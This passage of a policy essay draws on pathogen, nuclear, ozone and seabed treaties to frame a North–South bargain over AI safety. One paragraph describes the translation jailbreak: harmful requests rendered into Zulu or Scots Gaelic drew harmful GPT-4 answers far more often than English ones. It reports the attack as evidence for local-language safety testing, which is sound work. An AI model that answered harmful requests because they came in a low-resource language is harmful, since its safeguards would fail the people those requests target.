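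Incident reports are the closest equivalent, since other countries may not hear of a failure unless someone in the country where it happened reports it. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may already have the logs. Millions of people elsewhere may also be using the model, so the same fault could soon appear in Canada or Japan. A government has more information that others lack when a local company has modified an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, or when the damage shows up only in hospital or police records.

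Withholding such reports would also be harder to defend than charging for vaccine ingredients. The victims of the next failure might live in the country that withheld the report, and other poor countries, as well as the AI powers, would miss the warning. Pathogen negotiators have begun to separate notification from the sharing of material, and an AI agreement could do the same. Governments would send a short alert without conditions, while detailed logs and patient records would be available only to users who accepted terms on confidentiality and benefits. The African proposal to let only results leave the country would suit these records, which data localization laws may keep there anyway.

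Test data in local languages is valuable because safeguards can fail outside English. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79 percent of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1 percent in English. Newer models probably resist this attack better, but developers still need people who can tell whether medical advice in Hausa is dangerous or just badly phrased.

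This gives Nigerian experts something to sell, but it gives the Nigerian government little power over a treaty, because a developer can hire Hausa speakers in Kano or London without asking the government. Nigeria would also be among the main losers if nobody tested models in Hausa. It would therefore do better to cooperate on testing than to withhold test data. Under such an arrangement, the AI powers would pay for local testing teams and everyone would get safer models.

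A government could try to control these sources by law, as countries did with biological material. That would probably work for hospital records, but reports of AI failures also appear in newspapers and on social media. A strict law might mainly stop local researchers from warning others about these failures.

### Payment for training data

Training data has more commercial value than incident reports, and developing countries have begun to ask for a share of that value. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory paid licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to. Authors could not refuse, but developers would have to pay royalties once they earned money from the model. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and a central body would collect the money and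 distribute it to authors and publishers.

This is a compulsory licence of the kind developing countries defended at Doha, except that the users would be foreign companies and the owners who have to give permission and receive payment would include Indians. India's technology industry association objected to the plan because it wants lawfully accessed data to be free to use. Foreign publishers might object too, because they would lose the right to refuse and TRIPS permits only limited exceptions to copyright.

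At a rate of 1 percent, a developer that earned $2 billion a year in India would owe $20 million, close to what all the contributing companies together pay each year under the influenza framework. The cost would still be small for the developer, and an individual author's share might be tiny.

Unlike a claim to benefits for virus samples, India's claim is for payment for past and future work, regardless of how much that work matters for safety. Companies have already copied much of the public internet, so threatening to withhold it would achieve little. India's leverage would come from developers' desire to sell their models there, just as leverage in Love's plan for vaccines would come from the sale of the product. A small country could not do this alone, but the members of a regional bloc could adopt the same royalty or make the same demand for safety data.

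Royalties could also complicate a safety agreement. If India insisted that the agreement recognize its right to collect them, negotiators would have to settle a copyright dispute that also divides American authors and American AI companies. Keeping copyright out would be simpler. India would then have to decide whether it cared more about royalties or its say in the rules on frontier models, though it could pursue both in separate negotiations.

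### Whether to postpone the benefits

Negotiators who can't agree on benefits may want to settle the safety duties first. The pandemic treaty suggests that this brings early agreement on a text but a long delay before the treaty takes effect. Governments adopted the text in May 2025, but eighteen months later no country could sign it. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, ratification could take years more.

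Postponement was probably still useful. Governments probably could not have agreed on the whole PABS system in 2025, and by adopting the treaty they fixed the 20 percent target, which is now hard for richer countries to reopen. But the United States made most of its separate deals after the treaty's adoption, so by the time governments finish the annex, its promise of access to samples may be worth less to companies. An architect of the treaty also warned in September that delay could harm the process, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Moon argues that a rushed, weak annex would be dangerous too, because parliaments might refuse to ratify it.

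Older agreements show why developing countries insisted on linking signature to the annex. The Doha Declaration took effect without a solution for countries that lacked factories, and the solution that came later worked only once. The COVID-19 decision left tests and treatments for later, and members never added them. In both cases, richer countries already had what they wanted and could wait. The influenza framework settled the sharing of viruses and the main benefits in one document, and it has operated since 2011. But it was easier to put into practice because it covered one disease and was not a treaty that parliaments had to ratify.

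An AI agreement could avoid delaying every duty by phasing them in, as the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement does. Countries could start sending short incident alerts at once, while a developing country's duty to inspect data centres could wait until it received the promised help.

For benefits still in dispute, the parties could agree on a provisional payment that applied until they replaced it. The AI powers would then not save money by delaying, whereas companies in the PABS talks owe nothing under the new system until the treaty is in force. The AI powers would still have to accept some figure at the start, but a temporary sum for training and reporting offices would be easier to settle than a permanent formula for sharing the profits of a technology whose future value nobody can estimate.

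## The nuclear bargain: peaceful technology in return for giving up weapons

In its main text, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Almost every state has joined, so supporters of a bargain over AI often cite the NPT as a model. But while inspectors can measure whether a country has diverted uranium, nobody can measure whether another country has shared enough technology or negotiated sincerely.

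### What each side promised

The treaty recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires these members to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It also bars exports of nuclear material and specialized equipment to them without safeguards.

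Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and asks members that can help others develop it to do so, especially in developing areas. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) points out that countries without nuclear weapons also rely on one another's restraint. Chile, for example, benefits from Argentina's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, even if no one sells Chile a reactor.

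The treaty took effect in 1970 and had about 140 members by 1990. China and France joined in 1992. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) gives the number of members as 191, while *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) gives it as 190. The difference is probably due to North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

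The treaty's original term was 25 years. In 1995 its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Some developing countries, including Indonesia, preferred fixed periods, which would have made each renewal depend on the nuclear powers' conduct. But more than a hundred countries supported indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. The conference also adopted disarmament goals, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of bomb material. In a separate resolution, it called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

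Governments finished the test ban on time, but it has never taken effect because several countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Talks on bomb material never properly began, and the Middle East has no such zone. Majority voting had saved the NPT from the fate of the e-commerce moratorium, but because the extension was indefinite, the other members had lost their best means of pressure, the threat to let the treaty expire. In an AI agreement, poorer countries could ask for a fixed term that a majority could renew once the AI powers had delivered what they promised.

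### Supplier controls and India's exemption

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. Its members agreed to restrict sales of equipment for enrichment and reprocessing, both of which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. From 1992 the group also required customer countries not recognized as nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards.

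Many developing countries considered these controls a breach of Article IV, because a club they did not belong to was deciding what they could buy. The suppliers replied that the article protects only peaceful uses and does not oblige any country to sell a particular machine. The suppliers probably have the better legal case, but their controls made the promise of technology worth less than many members had expected. The developing countries' objection was an early version of the gatekeeping complaint about AI. Later American proposals went further. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) mentions the "Gold Standard" cooperation agreement, under which a country gives up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009.

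A 1978 US law barred civil nuclear trade with countries in India's position unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In objections published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), experts warned that changing this for India could have "far-reaching and potentially adverse implications" for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group nevertheless exempted India from its export rules. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards, kept other reactors for its weapons programme and stayed out of the NPT.

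The last governments to resist the exemption included Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, so the dispute did not set richer countries against poorer ones. But the exemption reduced the reward for joining the treaty. South Africa had dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991, and now a country that kept its bombs could buy reactors too. An AI agreement would have the same problem if an important non-member could import the same chips as members.

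### Brazil and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT but ran a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly at a site that inspectors visited. The inspectors mainly checked the material Iraq had declared. FAS, an American science policy group, explains that the IAEA's members then began a programme to detect undeclared activities, which led to a new legal document called the Additional Protocol. Under the protocol, countries report much more about their nuclear industry, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. About 140 countries have brought it into force since it became available in 1997, but it is voluntary.

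Brazil has refused to adopt the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, it said it would accept no additions to the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. It also has commercial secrets to protect, and in 2004 it would not let inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. The IAEA accepted a compromise that kept parts of them hidden. Brazil also argues that it already has extra oversight, because it and Argentina, once its nuclear rival, have inspected each other through a joint agency since 1991. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that its members could accept this arrangement in place of the Additional Protocol when considering sales of enrichment technology.

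A government may accept inspections at the start and reject later improvements because it thinks the other side has not kept its promises. That would be a serious problem for AI, since inspection methods are still immature and would need frequent changes. Letting a majority of members revise the rules would help with inspections as well as training limits. The agreement could also allow neighbouring countries to inspect each other, which might suit governments that distrust a distant agency.

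### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Some countries want their own enrichment plants because they fear that suppliers will cut off their fuel. Iran, for example, points to its stake in a French enrichment plant, which did not supply it with fuel after the 1979 revolution. To reduce such fears, the IAEA set up a bank of low-enriched uranium, the kind that most nuclear power stations use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million if governments contributed another $100 million, and they did. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received 90 tonnes of uranium in 2019, about enough to fill one large reactor.

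A country can buy from the nuclear fuel bank at market prices if its normal supply fails for political reasons and it complies with safeguards. Developing countries had worried that suppliers would use the bank as a reason to deny them enrichment technology, so a buyer doesn't have to give up the right to enrich uranium.

No country had drawn on the bank by 2025. It may still have reassured countries, as insurance can even if nobody claims on it. But there is little sign that it has persuaded any country to abandon enrichment, and one reactor's worth of fuel would not last long in a country with several reactors. A reserve of AI chips would be harder to maintain because chips become obsolete within years, while uranium keeps for decades. This is why Belfield thinks countries could not escape chip controls by stockpiling.

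### The 2026 review conference

NPT members review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on this language, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft forward because he saw no consensus. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*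 (2026).

Few of the disputes were between richer and poorer countries. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that Russia opposed text on North Korea that Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep. They also report that a paragraph on nuclear sharing, under which the United States stations nuclear weapons in allied countries, became vaguer with each draft until it disappeared.

The dispute over disarmament came closer to a divide between countries with the technology and countries without it. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986, but most of the cuts came from decisions by Washington and Moscow and treaties between them. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. The five recognized nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, leaving a call for "constructive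 dialogue". Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa complained about the nuclear powers' inflexibility in a joint statement with two richer countries, Ireland and New Zealand.

The NPT remains in force, and its next review conference is due in 2031. Failed conferences do not stop inspections, because the IAEA has its own board, which can decide by vote. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. An AI agreement could likewise keep its inspectorate independent of large political meetings.

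After the attacks on Iran, a government that had to declare its largest data centres might also fear that a rival would use the list to choose targets. Israel and the United States probably did not need IAEA records to find the facilities they bombed, though, as some had been publicly known for years.

### Whether technology bought participation

American officials present technical help as one of the treaty's rewards. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, US assistant secretary of state Ford (2018) described it as a benefit for the developing world. The IAEA helps countries plan power stations and use radiation to treat cancer, control insect pests and find groundwater. If such help was the main reason countries joined, those that most wanted nuclear technology should have been among the first to join.

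Argentina, Brazil and India all had ambitious nuclear power plans, but Argentina did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1995 and Brazil until 1998, and India has never joined. They could buy technology without joining. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The IAEA also gives technical help to its own members, including India and Pakistan, whether or not they belong to the NPT. Argentina and Brazil joined after suppliers tightened their rules in 1992, which fits the explanation that countries joined to get technology. But by then both countries had also replaced military governments with civilian ones and begun to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

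Egypt is a better example of a country joining in return for technology. It signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, when it wanted to buy power reactors from Western countries. The prospect of getting this technology helped persuade Egypt to make a lasting commitment, but it shelved the project after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and did not start building its first nuclear power station until 2022, with Russia as the supplier.

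Security probably mattered more than peaceful technology to many of the countries that could have built a bomb. West Germany and Japan had American protection and might have lost it by seeking their own weapons. A CNAS (2026) study of future proliferation lists US security commitments to allies among the main barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons so far. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, gives much of the credit to cooperation between the superpowers. Despite their rivalry, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted its allies to have independent arsenals.

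Supplier countries sometimes used access to technology as pressure. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and the United States threatened to curtail both its security ties and its nuclear energy cooperation with Seoul. South Korea, which already depended on American help for its reactors and stood to lose it, cancelled the purchase. In such cases, technology supported the treaty because the supplier could take it away, and recipients may distrust such help for the same reason.

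In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory and join the NPT in return for reactor fuel, financial help and assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia would respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had no independent control over the warheads and might have struggled to keep them, but its experience is still unlikely to encourage other governments to accept such deals.

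The decision was easier for most members because few developing countries in 1970 had the money or the engineers for a weapons programme. Most therefore gave up almost nothing by complying, and their neighbours' promises not to build weapons were enough to meet the participation condition, even without a single reactor. The offer of technology probably made the text easier to accept and gave governments something to show at home, but it does not seem to have been the decisive reason for most countries that could have built a bomb.

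The inspection side of the bargain has also had firmer funding than the technical help side. IAEA members must contribute to the regular budget, which pays for most safeguards inspections, but contributions to the main fund for technical help are voluntary. Developing countries have long asked for that fund to be as predictable as the money for safeguards.

### Whether the help spread weapons

Help with peaceful nuclear technology can also make weapons easier to build. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested this using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, particularly if they faced security threats. The link held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that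 no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, a source of help that earlier studies had left out. It found that countries receiving the programme's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the treaty because the IAEA both provides the help and inspects countries. But most IAEA projects have little to do with fuel, and equipment such as a hospital's radiotherapy machine does not help a country build a bomb.

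This correlation does not prove that civilian help caused the weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for such help, since it gets training and a cover story. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can also change the results. Researchers disputed Fuhrmann's argument the following year in an exchange in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). Kroenig's research links proliferation to sensitive assistance, such as help with producing bomb material.

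Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation may even slow a developing country's weapons programme. In Yugoslavia, Hymans's main case, foreign contacts gave nuclear scientists more freedom to pursue their own research or leave the country. One case cannot show how often this happens, but equipment is of little use to a government whose scientists leave or work on something else.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons than countries without them. Among countries that did pursue weapons, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors increase a country's technical ability, but they also draw attention from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and they make sanctions more expensive for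 a country that relies on imported fuel and parts.

Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measured different things. Many countries signed cooperation agreements and received training without building a power station. A country with trained scientists and a research reactor has gained knowledge but may have little to lose from sanctions, while a country that gets a fifth of its electricity from imported fuel has a lot to lose. Miller also attributes these restraints largely to governments that acted to prevent proliferation. Sharing was therefore safest when the recipient still depended on the supplier, but countries like Brazil and India were trying to escape that dependence.

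### Nuclear models for an AI agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would both spread a technology's benefits and check that nobody misuses it. The agency would certify countries for the Secure Chips Agreement, and the agreement would support the agency as the NPT supports the IAEA. Belfield expects such an agency to grow slowly. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not agree on standard inspection terms until the early 1970s.

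Belfield acknowledges that critics might call the chips agreement unfair because, like the NPT, it would divide countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chip exports, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify. This is a fair point about countries now under export controls, but it is less persuasive for a country that can buy chips freely today and would have to pass an inspection to keep doing so. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, whereas both superpowers supported the NPT from the start.

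*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the IAEA and four other security arrangements, including the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. It treats inspection as essential, because the Soviet Union employed more than 50,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that had no inspectors. It also recommends sharing AI's benefits to encourage countries to join an agreement, citing the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart. Its case studies show that these bodies offer benefits, but not that the benefits led countries to join.

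Wasil and colleagues' account of the IAEA's board is more useful for a North–South compromise. Of the board's 35 seats, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects the other 22 with attention to regional balance. An AI agency could reserve seats for the United States and China in the same way without giving them a majority. The two countries might accept this if the board judged only compliance with agreed rules, but they would probably want a veto over the rules themselves. Wasil and colleagues also note that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

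### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and if that much goes missing, the loss should eventually show up in a country's accounts. Inspectors could also count AI chips, and Belfield suggests that a chip registry could begin with reports from just six companies. But copying an AI model's weights leaves nothing missing for inspectors to detect. The nuclear approach therefore suits limits on training much better than controls on finished models.

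Nuclear technology also has a clearer line between civil and military use than AI does. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. A country that has reached 5 percent has already done most of the work of reaching 90 percent, so the line is less secure than it looks, but inspectors can measure which side of it a country is on. With AI, the same model, running on the same chips, might help a laboratory in Dhaka design a vaccine and help someone else design a virus.

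The NPT offered electricity and medicine in return for giving up bombs, and most governments had no use for a bomb. Under an AI agreement, however, the benefit and the restricted technology would often be the same thing. A country could accept somewhat older or more limited models instead, but it would be giving up something its companies and hospitals wanted.

Nuclear weapons have also spread slowly. Eighty years after the first test, nine countries have them, so the NPT has had time to survive failed conferences and to improve its inspections decades after its founding. If an AI agreement took as long to improve its inspections, falling training costs could by then have produced far more developers to inspect than its founders had planned for.

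## The ozone fund and the ocean treaties: payment, delay and trade pressure

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is better evidence than the nuclear treaty that money can persuade governments to join an agreement. India and China initially refused to join, but did so after richer countries set up a fund. The fund alone doesn't explain why they joined, because members also gave developing countries extra time and restricted trade with non-members, while industry found cheap substitutes for the chemicals.

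### The 1987 text

The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. Richer members agreed to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from factory and customs records.

Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1989). The delay was ten years, according to Dialogue Earth, and in the meantime the country could increase its use up to the 0.3-kilogram limit. India and China together had about 1.9 billion people, so they could have consumed around 570,000 tonnes a year. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* puts total consumption in 1986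 at about 1.16 million tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. The two countries could therefore have used about half as much as the whole world did before the treaty.

India and China stayed out anyway because they wanted money and technology before they joined. Both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators, and richer countries had emitted most of the CFCs already in the atmosphere. A few Western companies, including DuPont, were developing the substitutes, and ten more years alone would not have made the technology affordable.

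### The London changes of 1990

In June 1990, 53 countries meeting in London agreed to ban the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000 instead of halving their use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Developing countries would follow ten years later, and richer countries would pay into a new Multilateral Fund to help them.

The size of the fund depended on which countries joined the treaty. It started at $160 million for three years, and members could add up to $80 million if more countries joined, chiefly China and India. In June 1991 China announced that it would join, and members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's Parliament. In the year after the London meeting, 17 countries joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal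 Protocol*. India joined in 1992. The treaty now has 198 parties, which are every country in the world and the European Union.

The London changes also tied poorer countries' duties to the help they received. A developing country that could not comply because it had received too little money or technology could notify the other members, who had to meet and decide what to do before starting any proceedings against it. TRIPS gave developing countries no such protection. A similar rule would suit duties in an AI agreement that take time to meet, but other countries would probably not accept a late payment as an excuse for a forbidden training run.

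Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing members and a majority of the others. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the richer countries' CFC deadline from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* states that the Copenhagen adjustments are binding on all parties. An AI agreement could use the same voting rule to revise its training limits. Adding new chemicals is slower because each country must ratify the amendment. Ten years after members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of CFC substitutes that warm the climate, 22 of the 198 parties had not ratified the change, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

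### What the fund pays for

The fund covers the agreed extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment, pays $300,000 more for chemicals during the transition and saves $100,000 on energy. Its extra cost is $2.2 million. If a company from a richer country owns 40 percent of the factory, the fund leaves out that share and pays $1.32 million. The fund can also cover patents and royalties, so a factory can buy technology without its government forcing the owner to hand it over.

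The Multilateral Fund says it also finances plant closures, national ozone offices, and training for technicians and customs officers. It pays for some large projects in instalments. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories over about ten years, with each year's payment depending on verified cuts. Donors could stop paying if production continued, and China could receive money before it had closed all its factories.

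Seven developing and seven richer countries sit on the committee that runs the fund. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so that "neither donors nor recipients dominate" (Ozone Secretariat, *Executive Committee*). When all 14 vote, that means ten votes with at least four from each group, so seven donors and three recipients could not force a decision through. At the World Bank, by contrast, countries that provide more capital have more votes. The AI powers might accept equal votes over a fund more readily than equal votes over training limits, because the most they could lose is the money they had paid in.

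By the end of 2025, countries had pledged $5.14 billion to the fund, and it had approved $4.49 billion of spending and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The pledges average less than $150 million a year. The money has gone to projects in 144 developing countries. China received the most in the 1990s, followed by India.

At the Copenhagen meeting, developing countries were worried because many governments had not paid their contributions to the ozone fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported that France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were among those behind. Five years later, an Indian organization complained in Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol* that the fund had given the transition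 less support than the organization expected, partly because of cumbersome procedures and partly because donors intended this.

Even this fund, the most successful of its kind, has to renegotiate its income every three years, and the dispute over money continues. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was $965 million. The large carryover suggests that some projects have moved more slowly than planned, and that the gap between the panel's estimate and the agreed budget partly reflects how fast countries can spend. But the $360 million in new contributions falls far short of even the panel's lower estimate.

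### The ban on trade with non-members

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. The 1987 text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members were later to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and refuse new subsidies for such exports. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was not feasible.

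The pressure to join grew as more countries did. Suppose a country earns $10 million a year by exporting refrigerators and would have to spend $5 million a year to comply with the treaty. If members buy a fifth of its exports, a ban costs it $2 million a year, so it is better off staying out. Once members buy nine tenths, the ban costs $9 million and joining is cheaper. South Korea, which exported many appliances and electronic goods, joined in 1992, probably in large part to protect this trade. The ban also stopped companies from moving CFC production to a non-member and selling the chemicals back to members.

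A non-member could avoid the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and had reported its data. The restrictions therefore targeted the chemicals more than the country's refusal to sign. No government challenged the restrictions under world trade rules, though few had reason to, because nearly every country had joined the treaty.

An AI agreement would need a different kind of trade ban from the Montreal Protocol's, because few poorer countries export AI models and a ban on importing them would create little pressure. Refusing to sell chips to poorer countries would hurt them much more, but chipmakers would lose customers, whereas the Protocol's members were already giving up the goods they stopped importing. The Protocol's exemption for non-members that comply could make a chip ban fairer. A government that disliked the treaty's politics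 but accepted inspections and the training limit could still buy chips, so it would have less reason to call the ban a form of gatekeeping.

### How much each part contributed

Consumption fell by about 75 percent between 1986 and 1995, according to Down To Earth, and countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund can't explain the early fall, which came almost entirely from richer countries because developing ones did not have to freeze their CFC use until 1999. Its contribution came later, and by its own count its projects have eliminated about 510,000 tonnes of consumption and production. This figure probably overstates what the money achieved, because some factories would have switched anyway once CFCs became scarce.

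Cheap substitutes made every part of the treaty easier. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning, sometimes at a lower cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the benefits of the cuts to Americans, mainly from fewer skin cancers, would be more than a hundred times the cost, so the United States had good reason to cut its own use and help pay others to cut theirs. If the switch had cost developing countries ten times as much, the fund would have needed about $45 billion to approve the same projects, and donors might have refused.

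The fund was probably decisive for India and China, which had asked for help and joined within two years of being promised it. They also had reason to fear the trade ban, so the timing does not prove that money alone persuaded them. The ban probably mattered more for smaller exporters. The ten-year delay helped countries that needed time to convert their factories, but it had failed to bring in India and China on its own. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, traces the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the guidelines on technology, but warns against copying it elsewhere. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, likewise calls the treaty "remarkably particular".

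Atmospheric measurements also provide an independent check on what governments report. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. After Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, emissions fell again. In November 2026 members were discussing a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, many planned for the Global South. Atmospheric measurements can't detect an unreported training run, so verifying an AI agreement would depend more on access to data centres.

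### The seabed terms of 1982

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea promised developing countries a share of deep-seabed mining, an industry that did not yet exist. In the 1970s, several companies expected to mine metal-rich lumps, called nodules, from the seabed beyond any country's waters. The UN General Assembly had declared this area "the common heritage of mankind" in 1970, and the 1982 convention set out how to apply that principle.

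A company that wanted to mine the seabed had to propose two sites of equal value. A new International Seabed Authority would keep one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, the private company had to supply its own on fair commercial terms. It also had to pay the Authority fees and a share of its production or profits, which the Authority would distribute with particular attention to developing countries. Limits on seabed production protected countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo).

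President Ronald Reagan rejected these terms in July 1982. The US government objected to the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and a procedure under which the mining rules could have been changed without American consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and most other industrialized countries signed but did not ratify.

The countries that stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention lost little by waiting. Metal prices fell, so no company was in a hurry to mine. Developing countries had tried to keep the mining rules in one package with the navigation rules, which mattered a great deal to naval powers. But the United States maintained that the navigation rules were customary law, which it could rely on without joining.

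By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later, but almost all of them were developing countries. The Authority would have had few members able to pay for it or mine the seabed. In 1994 governments negotiated an agreement that removed compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and a $1 million annual fee for mining companies. The Enterprise would have to work through joint ventures and buy its technology commercially. Groups of countries with large investments in seabed mining, or large needs for the metals, gained the power to block decisions in the Authority's council.

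Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The United States, whose objections had shaped the revision, never joined. Developing countries kept the reserved sites and the principle of sharing revenue, but by 2025 there was no revenue to share because nobody had mined the international seabed commercially.

The seabed negotiations are a warning for AI demands that involve compulsory transfer, such as a right to copies of frontier models. The countries that would have received seabed technology had a majority in the negotiations, but its owners could keep it by staying out, and they faced no trade ban if they did. Changing the terms to suit a powerful country did not guarantee that it would join. If poorer countries make similar concessions on AI, they might give up important benefits before the AI powers have committed to anything.

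### The high seas treaty

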